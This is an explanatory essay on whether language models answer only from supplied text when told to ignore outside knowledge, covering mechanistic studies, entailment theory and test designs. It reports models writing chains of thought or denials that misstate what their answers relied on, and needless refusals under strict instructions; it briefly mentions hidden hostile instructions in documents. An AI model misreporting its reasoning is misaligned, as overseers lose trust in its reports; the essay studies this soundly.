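# Whether language models reason only from the text they are given when told to ignore outside knowledge

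## The instruction and the two sources of an answer

A context-only instruction is a line in a prompt that tells a language model to answer from the text it is given and set aside what it learned in training. People add such lines when they ask a model about a contract, a company's internal files or a list of logical premises. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a prompt containing the statement "The capital of France is London", the instruction "Only listen to the context", and the question "What is the capital of France?" The correct answer is London, but it changes to Paris if the instruction is "Ignore the context".

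The supplied statement is the context. The fact that Paris is the capital is part of the model's stored knowledge, which it holds in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Papers also call this parametric knowledge, or the prior. When context and stored knowledge disagree, as they do here, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. If stored knowledge influences the answer after the user has ruled it out, that influence is a leak. The answer "Paris" would be an obvious leak, but if the context had given Paris as the capital, the model could have answered from memory and nobody reading the reply would know.

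### Why no switch separates the two sources

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns the prompt into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Each calculation uses both the model's weights and the context.

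Inside each layer, attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another, and feed-forward layers then process the information at each place. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the heads to routers. In the France case, a head can carry "London" from the first line to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. According to experiments by Sun and colleagues, summarised in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), heads may fail to retain the information they carried, and feed-forward layers may overwrite it with stored knowledge.

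If some parts of a model handled memory and others handled context, an engineer could turn the memory parts off. Zhuoran Jin and colleagues proposed a division close to this in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024). They ranked attention heads by how much each contributed to the memorised answer or to the context's answer, and labelled the top 5% on each list "memory heads" and "context heads".

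The labels depended on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested Gemma-2b, a small open model, on questions about world capitals. They identified the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context's answer when the false claim was a single sentence. When the false claim was a fluent paragraph, removing two of those four heads lowered that probability. Removing more heads did not always have a larger effect. With a fluent false paragraph, the probability of the memorised answer was 0.03 with no heads removed, 0.12 with one removed, 0.24 with three and 0.14 with ten.

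Minder and colleagues found a single number inside a language model that seems to largely control whether it answers from the context or from memory. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B (trained it further on examples of the task) to obey both "Only listen to the context" and "Ignore the context", then looked for where in the network the instruction takes effect. The number is the position of the model's internal state along one direction after layer 16. When the researchers deleted the written instruction and set this number by hand, to 6 for context and −6 for memory, the model gave the right answer in both modes on 83% of examples, compared with 95% with the written instruction. The same direction also worked in the version of the model without the extra training, at 73%.

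Still, the knob only shifts the model's choice between two answers, without removing what it learned in training. One of the paper's arithmetic examples shows why removing that knowledge would be a bad idea. The context includes the statement 5 = 9, and the model has to calculate (5 + 1)/2. The answer that follows from the context is 5, but the model needs its learned arithmetic to reach it. Both the fine-tuning and the knob worked better when the answer was explicit in the context than when the model had to derive it. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), which steers models without fine-tuning, likewise reports that copying from the context is easier to induce than recall from memory.

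Even the answer "London" depends on the weights, because the model needs stored knowledge of English and of what a capital is to understand the question. The instruction must therefore exclude only some stored knowledge, and people disagree about which.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

Models often write something before the answer. Given the France prompt and a request to think step by step, a model might write that the text names London as the capital, that the question asks for the capital, and that the answer is therefore London. This intermediate text is a chain of thought. He, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, describe the output as one sequence, first the tokens of the chain and then the tokens of the answer. The probability of each token depends on the prompt and on every token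 before it:

P(output | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The chain of thought becomes part of the model's input before it answers. If the chain includes the words "in reality the capital is Paris", the model computes its answer from text that now contains its stored knowledge.

A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-4.1*, GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, because it produces no internal chain of thought before answering. Users can still get it to write one by asking.

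He and colleagues point out that in most training of this kind, the reward covers only the correctness of the final answer and its format. The reward does not depend on whether the chain led to the answer, and they warn of "decorative" chains that stray from the real line of deduction. A model may write "I will rely only on the text provided" and then answer London. That sentence is evidence of the model's stated source, but it takes an experiment to determine what the answer depended on.

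### How people word the instruction

He and colleagues include their version of the instruction in a prompt for logic puzzles: "Assume all premises are true. Do not rely on prior world knowledge." The model must label each statement true if the premises entail it, false if they contradict it, and unknown if they do neither. The puzzles join everyday sentences in ways that make no sense in the real world. In one, a statement about olive oil follows from a statement about coral reefs. General knowledge doesn't help a model find the answer, though the model may still use it.

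Anthropic's guide *Reduce hallucinations* recommends that users asking about documents tell Claude to "only use information from provided documents and not its general knowledge". An October 2025 copy of the guide warned that its techniques for reducing false statements "don't eliminate them entirely", but the current copy doesn't include this warning.

OpenAI offers developers two wordings. The strict one begins "Only use the documents in the provided External Context to answer the User Query". Under it, the model must give a fixed refusal when the documents do not contain the answer, and repeat it even if the user insists. The looser one makes the documents the default source but adds that "you can use some of your own knowledge" if the question needs other basic knowledge and the model is confident.

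Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* is the most open of the three about failure. It warns that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, the model "may revert to its training data rather than your prompt". To prevent this, it suggests a much stricter wording, which forbids the model to use its own knowledge, common sense or inference, and tells it to treat any detail missing from the context as "completely untruthful". This conflicts with the guide's advice elsewhere to avoid a blanket "do not infer", which can stop the model from doing basic logic or arithmetic, and to ask instead for deductions based strictly on the text.

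These wordings ask for different things, and a model that ignores one may be obeying another. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, separate three instructions that prompts often blur. Applied to the France case, they give these correct answers:

| Instruction | The context gives London as the capital | The context does not mention France |
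|---|---|---|
| Use only the context | London | "I don't know" |
| Use the context first, then memory | London | Paris |
| Use memory first, then the context | Paris | Paris |

The top two rows agree whenever the context contains an answer, so a test built only from contradicted facts cannot tell them apart.

### Who needs the instruction to hold

The most common users of this instruction are people with documents that the model has never seen, or that have changed since its training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before then has learned the old answer. A user who pastes in the new result wants the model to use it. The same goes for this year's price list or a revised staff handbook.

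Lawyers need a model to keep even more strictly to the text, because the contract or statute in front of them may depart from the usual wording, and the case may be about that difference. If the model fills in the usual wording, its answer describes a different document. Anthropic's guide gives an example from legal work, a prompt that asks Claude to review a privacy policy for compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and to base its analysis only on quotes from the policy. The prompt includes the policy but not the law, so Claude has to use the knowledge of the GDPR in its weights and can't follow even this example instruction quite literally.

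Researchers who test logic want to know whether a model can follow an argument, but a model can label an argument correctly just by recognising that its conclusion is true. Forecasters have a similar problem when they test a model on a past election and tell it to reason only from what people knew before polling day. If the model learned the result in training, it can appear to predict well when it is only recalling the result.

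Other users want a model to draw on outside knowledge. It should not accept every false claim in a document or follow hostile instructions hidden in it. Minder and colleagues describe a reader who asks a model for the main argument of a newspaper opinion piece and then for criticisms of it. The model needs only the article for the first request but needs outside knowledge for the second. Developers therefore cannot solve the problem by training a model to always trust its context.

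### Default and instructed behaviour

If a model is given the sentence "The capital of France is London" and isn't told whether to rely on the text or on its own knowledge, its answer shows its default behaviour. Many studies measure only this default, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence about whether models follow an instruction to ignore outside knowledge.

In one of the larger tests of the default, Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 open models 47,299 prompts, each of which stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked what that country's capital is. On average the models gave the memorised capital about 30% of the time, and larger models tended to do so more often. But a model's rate could change greatly with the wording of the prompt. Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital when asked the question, but it did so 95% of the time when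 the researchers replaced the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of one model's answers that followed the context from 29% to 93%, and lowered another's by almost 39 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the balance between memory and context "is not a stable, model-level property". They used raw text without chat formatting and limited replies to ten tokens, which leaves no room for a chain of thought. The percentages therefore do not measure how often the assistants people use would fail, but they do show that a small change to the text can shift the balance.

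A passage can also displace a model's trained answer without containing a competing one. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues that tested six models on questions they could answer correctly without a passage. When a passage was placed before the question, the models disregarded the trained answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. A model that drops a correct answer when given an irrelevant passage is not following any instruction.

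*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested six commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without giving them any facts to work from. A strict prompt told them to answer "using only the provided facts", while a permissive one invited them to add their own knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer, the models scored 0.299 under the permissive prompt and 0.035 under the strict one. A low score is the desired result under the strict prompt, because the models had no facts they were allowed to use. The result shows that these models mostly hold back remembered answers when told to, but not that they keep memory out of their answers when they are given facts.

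An early version of Canedo's study compared models given facts and the strict prompt with models given neither. Supplying facts seemed to make answers worse on questions that needed three or four linked facts, but the instruction had caused the difference, and Canedo retracted the finding. The study did not measure how much the strict prompt worsens answers when the facts are correct, because that prompt also required a special answer format and changing the scoring rule reversed the result.

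The effect of the instruction also varies between model families. Wu and colleagues compared the three instructions in the table on open models from 2024. When the context contradicted the models' memory, switching to "use only the context" raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 models by nearly 20 points and lowered that of Llama 3.1 models by up to 10. Even when the context was right, this instruction lowered accuracy by up to 17 points. In a sample of the new errors, more than half were needless "I don't know" answers, and for some models nearly all were.

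Variations on the France prompt raise most of the important questions about the instruction. Does "only the context" allow the model to assume that a country has one capital? If the model answers London, how could an experimenter tell whether what it learned about Paris in training affected how it reached that answer? If the text never mentions France, does the model reply that the text doesn't give the answer? Can it judge an argument by its form when the conclusion is absurd? Can it work out where the French parliament sits if London is the capital? Can it answer as someone who had never heard of Paris would? When it writes that it used only the text, is that true, and what would make such reports true more often?

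## What "only the given facts" can mean

A model needs some stored knowledge just to read a text, such as what "born" means in "Ann was born in Paris". A glossary in the prompt would not remove this need, because the model would already have to understand the words in the definitions.

A model also needs rules of inference, and a user cannot supply these just by adding them to the text. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), showed why with a short dialogue about an argument from Euclid:

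- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them, and it challenges Achilles to make it accept Z by logic alone. Achilles asks it to accept another statement, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not that Z follows from A, B and C, so Achilles has to add D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later he is still adding statements, and the Tortoise counts 1,001 steps so far and expects several million more.

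In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", Achilles mistakenly treats a rule of inference as another premise. Each statement he adds gives the Tortoise one more thing to reason from, but the Tortoise still has to draw the conclusion. A user can likewise put the rule "from 'if P then Q' and P, conclude Q" in a prompt, but the model still has to apply it, and it learned how to do that in training.

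### Three readings of the instruction

Any workable version of the instruction therefore allows some outside knowledge. How much depends on what it means for an answer to follow from the text. Suppose the text, T, is "Ann was born in Paris in 1990. Tom was born in Paris in 1994", and C is a possible conclusion.

On the formal reading, a conclusion C follows from a text T only if the logical form of the sentences guarantees it. Logical words like "and", "not", "if" and "some" keep their usual meaning, while other words, such as "Ann", "Paris" and "born", can stand for anything. C follows from T, written T ⊨ C, if no interpretation of the non-logical words makes T true and C false.

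The literal reading adds a set M, which contains the definitions of the words and the truths of arithmetic. C follows if T and M together guarantee it (T ∪ M ⊨ C).

The common-sense reading adds a set B, which contains whatever any reader of the text would take for granted, except what the text contradicts. The condition becomes T ∪ M ∪ B ⊨ C.

| Question about Ann and Tom | Formal | Literal | Common-sense |
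|---|---|---|---|
| Was anyone born in Paris in 1990? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was Ann born before Tom? | Not settled | Yes | Yes |
| Was Ann born in France? | Not settled | Not settled | Yes |
| Does Ann speak French? | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

To work out that Ann was born before Tom, a model needs to know what "before" means and that 1990 is less than 1994. To work out that she was born in France, it needs a fact about geography. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, discuss a similar inference, from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France". They point out that the second sentence doesn't strictly follow from the first, because Paris could come to belong to another country. They also assume that "Paris" means the European city and not the one in Texas, which is something else a reader has to supply.

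The formal reading can leave even simple questions open. Suppose the context is "The capital of France is London" and the question is whether Paris is the capital of France. The word "the" implies that France has only one capital, so the answer is no if London and Paris are different cities. But in formal logic two names can refer to the same thing, and the text does not rule that out. A model that answers "no" is using outside knowledge that London and Paris are different cities, although hardly any user would object to that.

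### The dispute over textual entailment

Researchers were already arguing about this in the 2000s, when they began building systems to recognise textual entailment, where one piece of text implies another. The best-known competitions for these systems were the PASCAL challenges. Under the most widely cited definition, which Korman and colleagues quote from Dagan and colleagues, a text entails a statement if people reading the text would typically infer that the statement is "most probably true".

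This definition allows a lot of background knowledge. The first PASCAL dataset included a sentence describing Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state, and officially labeled it as entailing "The national language of Yemen is Arabic". The sentence doesn't mention language, so a reader has to assume that Yemen, like most countries, has a national language, and that an Arab state's would be Arabic.

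Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch objected in 2005 that there was little guidance on how much knowledge of the world and of language a system needs, according to the summary in *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025). Two people could therefore label the Yemen example differently even though both had read it correctly. Manning replied in 2006 that the aim was to model the inferences of a typical, informed and attentive reader who uses everyday knowledge.

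Manning's answer makes sense for a search engine. Someone looking for articles about Algerians in France would want to find one about Algerians in Paris. It is less helpful for a context-only instruction, because the user has asked the model to ignore some of the background knowledge a typical reader would use, and the "typical reader" standard doesn't specify which part.

Korman and colleagues make the definition more precise in two ways. First, they define entailment by what readers would be justified in inferring, rather than what readers would think probable. If John enters a raffle with a million tickets, he almost certainly loses, but "John entered the raffle" does not entail "John lost". For the same reason, the table leaves open whether Ann speaks French. Second, they make entailment relative to a group of readers. "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails that he is from New Zealand if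 the readers are New Zealanders, but not if they have never heard of Tauranga.

Ordinary readers can also be stricter than logicians. If 30 people died in a train accident, then it is true that 27 people died, but the guidelines for a later challenge did not count this as an entailment. Korman and colleagues suggest that people read "27 people died" as "only 27 people died". They also exclude conclusions that require a long proof, since a typical reader could not work them out. Excluding these is sensible for a search engine but wrong for a logic puzzle, where the user wants the model to find conclusions that are hard to see.

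Jayaweera and colleagues tested what happens when a model always fills in background knowledge. They used 2,000 pairs of sentences from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, in which each pair is labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman with a big grin and the second is "The woman has been shot". In one condition, the model wrote down a piece of common sense relevant to the pair, then chose a label with that text included in its prompt.

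With the added knowledge, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on contradictions rose from 53% to 66%, but its accuracy on pairs where the first sentence left the question open fell from 57% to 32%. A newer model, gpt-oss-120b, showed the same pattern, with accuracy on open questions falling from 96% to 74%. The two conditions also used differently worded prompts, so the added knowledge may not explain the whole change. Adding the knowledge only when another model rated it as very helpful raised overall accuracy for both models, but the rating model had seen the correct label, which nobody would have when using a model on a new document.

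It can be hard even to separate what a sentence means from what people assume. Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, study sentences like "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife". According to formal theories of meaning, this implies only that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife, but most people take it to mean that he has a wife. The four small models in the study mostly agreed with people, but the researchers had fine-tuned them on examples labelled with human judgments. The researchers also found that the models relied on shallow patterns in the wording.

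### Unstated premises and missing facts

"Ann was born in Paris, so she was born in France" is an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. It is formally invalid as written but becomes valid if the reader adds "Paris is in France". When a model is told to judge the argument using only the given facts, the correct answer depends on whether that instruction allows the added premise.

Some limit on added premises is necessary, because a reader can make any argument valid by adding "if the premises are true, the conclusion is true". Even "Ann was born in Paris, so she owns a horse" would become valid. One sensible limit is to add only premises that the intended readers would have accepted before they saw the conclusion.

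Readers also need a rule for statements that the text neither supports nor rules out. Such statements are false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption. The closed-world assumption works for a station's departure board, because if no 3:15 train to Leeds is listed, there isn't one. It would be dangerous with a patient's notes, because a patient whose notes don't mention penicillin could still be allergic to it. The right choice depends on whether the writer meant the text to be complete.

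A simple closed-world rule can also contradict the text. "Ann was born in Paris or Lyon" implies neither that she was born in Paris nor that she was born in Lyon. If the model treats both claims as false, it has to conclude that she was born in neither city.

This choice is often implicit in the prompt. The logic puzzles of He and colleagues are open-world because they include an "unknown" label. Google suggests telling the model to treat missing details as "completely untruthful", which is close to closed-world. Suppose a customer asks whether a shop gives refunds, and the shop's policy document doesn't mention them. The model could reasonably say no under Google's wording, but under an open-world instruction it should say that the document doesn't answer the question.

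### Real-world facts in fiction

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in fiction. Conan Doyle never mentions how many nostrils Sherlock Holmes has, but readers assume he has two. They can also work out that Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, because the real Baker Street is nearer to Paddington.

Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, explained such cases using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A claim is true in the Holmes stories if, among the worlds where someone tells the stories as known fact, it is true in the ones most like ours. Another version of the theory replaces our world in this comparison with the world as the author's community believed it to be.

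García-Carpintero explains in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* that Lewis also offered a stricter analysis for people who tell others "not to read anything into a fiction that is not there explicitly". It includes every world in which someone tells the story as known fact, even worlds where Baker Street is next to Waterloo, so the stories do not establish which station is nearer to Baker Street.

The strict analysis resembles the literal reading of a context-only instruction. The other two resemble the common-sense reading, but they add different background facts. *Fictional truth* discusses an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, in which a storyteller whose culture believes the earth is flat describes sailors going far out to sea. The sailors are on a globe if readers fill in facts from the real world, but they could fall off the edge if readers fill in what the storyteller's culture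 believes.

The same choice comes up with ordinary documents. Suppose someone wrote in a 1985 letter that Ann works in Bonn, and the user asks whether she works in her country's capital. Bonn was the capital of West Germany then but isn't the capital of Germany now. The instruction "Use common sense" doesn't specify which date the model should use.

Philosophers also disagree about how many real-world facts count as true in a story. On a generous version of the rule, facts about the 2016 American election are true in the Holmes stories. García-Carpintero reports that Proudfoot finds this absurd, while Franzén accepts it. A forecaster who gives a model old newspapers and asks it to predict an election would want it to ignore such facts.

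Lewis's work is also useful for documents that contradict themselves. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. The literal reading includes the fact that 30 and 60 are different numbers, so on that reading a contract that gives the notice period as 30 days on one page and 60 on another implies even unrelated claims, such as that the moon is made of cheese. Conan Doyle made a similar mistake when he put Dr Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another.

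Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggests splitting an inconsistent story into consistent parts and compares two ways to combine them. In the first, a claim is true in the story only if it is true in every part, so Watson has a wound but its location is unsettled. In the second, which Lewis came to prefer, a claim is true if it is true in at least one part. It is then true that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both. Under the second method, a model reading the contract would report both notice periods without claiming that both apply.

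The comparison with fiction is imperfect. Nobody can find out the blood type of Inspector Lestrade, a detective in the Holmes stories, because Conan Doyle never decided it, but information missing from a real contract or medical record usually exists somewhere else. A model can therefore supply that information correctly and still disobey the instruction to use only the given facts.

### Four demands in one instruction

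People who write "use only the given facts" may mean any of four things, and a model may do one of them well and another badly.

People who tell a model to use only the given facts may want it to follow the text where the text contradicts what the model learned. If the text says that Paris is in Italy and that Ann was born in Paris, the model should answer that she was born in Italy. The text contains a replacement for the learned fact, so the model only has to use it.

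Users may want the model not to fill gaps in the text. If they ask for Ann's birthday and the text gives only the year, the model should answer that the text doesn't give the full date. If Ann is a famous person whose birthday the model learned in training, it has to withhold an answer that is probably true, with no other answer in the text to copy instead.

Someone who tells a model to use only the given facts may want it to judge what follows from the premises, whether or not they are true. "Everyone born in Paris speaks only Dutch; Ann was born in Paris; so Ann speaks only Dutch" is a valid argument with a false premise. Korman and colleagues point out that people can infer something without believing it, as when they assume a claim to show that it leads to an absurd result. People find it harder to judge what follows when the conclusion is hard to believe, an effect called belief bias.

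Finally, users may want the model to reason as if it had never learned something. A forecaster might ask it to predict an election whose result it already knows, using only articles published before polling day. Those articles don't contradict the result or give the model a different one to use, and refusing to answer wouldn't give the forecaster a prediction. The model has to estimate how likely each outcome looked at the time, without letting the result affect its estimate. It also has to ignore what it learned because of the result, such as later explanations of why the winner's campaign succeeded.

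These demands can also conflict with getting a true answer, which users often want. A model that corrects the location of Paris may help a user who mistyped it, but it ruins the exercise for a teacher who changed it on purpose.

### Errors and ordinary reading

Some uses of outside knowledge are errors on all three readings. If the text says that Ann was born in Paris and that Paris is in Italy, a model that answers that she was born in France has replaced a given fact with outside knowledge. Knowing what "born" means or applying a rule of inference also draws on outside knowledge, but is not an error on any of the readings.

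The hard cases are those where the text leaves a gap and the model fills it. A useful test is to write out the premise the model added and ask whether the user would accept it as part of the text. Most people who ask about Ann would accept "Paris is in France". But if a contract leaves out the notice period, a model might answer "30 days" because most contracts of that kind give 30 days. A lawyer would not accept "this contract has a notice period of 30 days" as an added premise, because the question is about this contract, which might be unusual. As with the raffle, the answer may well be right, but the text does not justify it.

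Critics can object that this line is arbitrary, because nobody has a complete list of what "any reader" knows and no sharp boundary separates the meaning of "Paris" from facts about Paris. If one researcher counts "France" as correct and another counts it as a leak of outside knowledge, they can report opposite results from the same outputs.

The best reply builds on the idea that entailment is relative to a group of readers. What counts as entailed depends on who will use the answer, and a user or researcher can choose that group before seeing any outputs. Two researchers who choose different groups are measuring different things, and anyone comparing their results can see why they differ. Some cases will still be borderline, but inventing the notice period and moving Ann's birthplace back to France are not.

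This reply is weaker for language models. Human annotators without training in chemistry would not see that "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" implies that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, because they don't know that the two names refer to the same compound. Their ignorance keeps their inferences close to an ordinary reader's. A model may have learned that fact as thoroughly as it learned that Paris is in France. To keep to the common-sense reading, it has to estimate what another group of people knows, and the instruction "use only the text" contains no information about that group.

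Users can avoid much of this difficulty by naming the facts they care about. "Don't assume a notice period if the contract doesn't give one" is much less ambiguous than "use only the given facts" and makes violations easier to recognise.

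## How a test can show that outside knowledge was used

When a passage agrees with what a model already knows, a right answer could have come from the passage or from that knowledge. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) gave several models 50 simple questions with passages that agreed with well-known facts. Every model scored at or near 100%, but these scores don't show that any of them needed the passages.

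*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that adding more questions doesn't help if each comes with only one passage. Suppose a model answers every such question correctly. A lookup table that pairs each question with the model's answer would give the same answers without using the passages, so no score based on those answers can distinguish the model from the table. But if each question also comes with a second passage that supports a different answer, the table can be right for only one passage in each pair, so its accuracy is at most 50%.

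### A causal definition

An answer is context-only if it would have been the same whatever the model had learned about the matter. If c is the context and k is what the model learned about the matter, the condition is:

answer(c, k) = answer(c, k′) for every k and k′

When a model picks its words at random from a set of probabilities, the probability of each answer has to stay the same.

Suppose three copies of a model have the same English, arithmetic and any background knowledge the user allows, but differ in what they learned in training about the capital of France. One learned that it is Paris, another learned that it is Rome, and the third learned nothing about it. All three are then given a context that gives London as the capital. If they all answer London, their answers are context-only. If the first answers Paris and the second answers Rome, both used knowledge from training.

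The definition covers only the final answer. A model could write "in reality the capital is Paris" in its chain of thought and still answer London, as it would have after any other training.

Nobody can run this comparison exactly, because it would require retraining the model on data in which every trace of the fact was different. Paris's status as capital, for example, affects what people write about its parliament, embassies and history. Researchers instead keep the trained model and vary the context, the names in it, or whether the model could have learned the fact.

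### Changing a fact in the passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took a passage that said the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 and changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". They then asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War. The answer "Germany" comes from outside knowledge, because it is no longer in the passage.

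A careful version of this test has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a passage, and keep it if the model gives the real-world answer.
2. Ask it with the original passage, and keep it if the model is still right.
3. Change the fact everywhere in the passage, including in sentences that depend on it.
4. Ask again in a new conversation, and record whether the model gives the passage's answer, the remembered answer or something else.

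The third step is easy to get wrong. If a research paper reports a result in both its text and a table, and the researcher changes only the text, a model can copy the old answer from the table. The model would then seem to have used outside knowledge even though it used only the paper it was given. Xu and colleagues checked their edited papers for remaining support for the old answer, and people reviewed every pair of papers used in the final test.

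This design gives the clearest evidence that a model used outside knowledge. It gives weaker evidence that a model reasons only from the text, because one that answers "Taiwan" may still rely on memory when it knows a fact better or the passage is less direct.

Studies with altered passages can also differ in which answer they count as correct. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test that puts a plausible wrong answer into a passage and counts only abstention as correct. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, score answers against real-world facts, even when the passage supports a different answer. A model that perfectly obeyed a context-only instruction would score badly on the altered passages in both tests, so their error rates do not measure how often models use outside knowledge.

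### Deleting the needed fact

Researchers can also remove the fact needed to answer a question and see whether the model supplies it anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) uses existing datasets in which the needed information is missing. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions that the passage seems to answer but doesn't. In MuSiQue, each question needs several documents and one is missing. For example, a question might ask where a film's director was born when the model has the document that names the director but not the one that gives the birthplace.

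If a model is asked for a person's birthplace and the text doesn't give it, the correct response is that the text doesn't contain the answer. A model that gives the right birthplace either remembered it or guessed. A lucky guess is far more likely on a yes-or-no question than on an exact date. The researcher should also compare the reply with the model's answer when it has no documents, because a model can fill the gap with something false that it learned in training.

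An abstention shows that the model held back an answer, but a model that always abstains would get a perfect score if the text answered none of the questions. The test therefore needs some questions that the text does answer.

### Invented names and worlds

Basmov and colleagues changed "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights" to "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights". No model has learned anything about the Zogloxians, so a correct answer must come from the text or from a general idea of what people fight for. A high score shows that the model can read the text, but not that it would ignore what it had learned about a real subject.

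Researchers need the same task with real names to measure the effect of memory. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 Wikipedia introductions, with 12 questions and ten fictitious versions for each. The researchers replaced names, dates and numbers under rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if a text mentioned fourteen casualties, the new numbers of dead and injured had to add up to the new total. They also searched Wikipedia and the web to check that the invented names did not exist.

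All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions of reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details. But when they were wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Familiar names seem to help a model reason in some way other than letting it recall the answer, so the gap in performance between the real and fictitious versions doesn't measure how often models answered from outside knowledge.

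The test must use the same questions for both versions of a text. An earlier benchmark, CofCa, also showed a gap between real and fictitious texts, but it used different questions for the two. Tighidet and colleagues argue that this could explain the whole gap.

Invented names can also show that outside knowledge affected ratings, which have no correct answer. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer surveys as people who knew little about the products. They paired real products with invented ones, such as psyllium husk with "Psyllyer humb". When the prompt said that the person had never heard of the real product, two models each denied knowing it in all 96 questions. Yet under the same condition, five models rated real products with favourable facts an average of 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts on a seven-point scale,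 so the denials were poor evidence that the models had set their knowledge aside.

This conclusion depends on how well the twins match. The researchers dropped any invented name that a model claimed to recognise, but a name can still sound pleasant or dangerous. When the models weren't role-playing, they rated the invented twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than those of unfavourable ones.

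### Crossing validity with belief

To find out whether a model judges validity or just agrees with conclusions it believes, researchers need all four combinations of valid or invalid arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. Here is a simple set, in which "blickets" is a made-up word:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All dogs are blickets. All blickets are mammals. So all dogs are mammals. | All dogs are blickets. All blickets are fish. So all dogs are fish. |
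| Invalid | All dogs are blickets. All mammals are blickets. So all dogs are mammals. | All dogs are blickets. All fish are blickets. So all dogs are fish. |

A model that reasons only from the given text should treat both arguments in a row the same way, so any difference between the columns is a content effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model accepts 95% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 75% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, it accepts 30% and 10%. Believable conclusions raise acceptance by 20 percentage points whether or not the argument is valid. If the test included only valid arguments with believable conclusions and invalid arguments with unbelievable ones, the model would be right 92.5% of the time. On the other two kinds of argument, it would be right only 72.5% of the time, because judging them by believability gives the wrong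 answer.

"Dogs" and "mammals" often appear together in ordinary writing, and that association alone could make the model more likely to accept the argument. A content effect therefore doesn't prove that the model used a belief about dogs.

### Twin versions with one hidden fact

Some tests put the forbidden knowledge in the prompt. In a scene from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a model plays a game character who doesn't understand Spanish. Two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks the character what they said. The model can read the Spanish, but the character should not be able to tell the companion what it means.

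Each scene has a twin with the same character and question but a different object and place. Zhang subtracts the percentage of replies that mention the twin's fact from the percentage that mention the scene's own fact. In a made-up example, if 60 of 100 replies mention the scene's own fact and 10 mention the twin's, the difference is 50 percentage points. A character who always guesses "the basement" will be right in one version and wrong in the other, so the guesses cancel out.

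This design comes close to the causal definition, because the researcher changes one fact available to the model and keeps everything else the same. This is possible only because the fact is in the prompt. A model may be better or worse at ignoring a sentence in the prompt than a fact in its weights, so the result may not apply to stored knowledge.

### Events before and after the training cutoff

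A model's training data contains nothing about events after its cutoff date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) uses this limit to test whether models can ignore outcomes they learned in training. Nine models answered 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the prompt told them to use only knowledge from before a date that preceded every outcome. If the instruction works, a model should predict events before and after its cutoff equally well. Better predictions for events before the cutoff suggest that the model used what it had learned about their outcomes.

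Like CofCa, though, this design compares different questions, so the earlier events may have been easier to predict. Using models with different cutoffs helps, because the same question can then be about an event that falls before one model's cutoff and after another's. The cutoff can also be blurry, since training data may contain little about the last few months before it.

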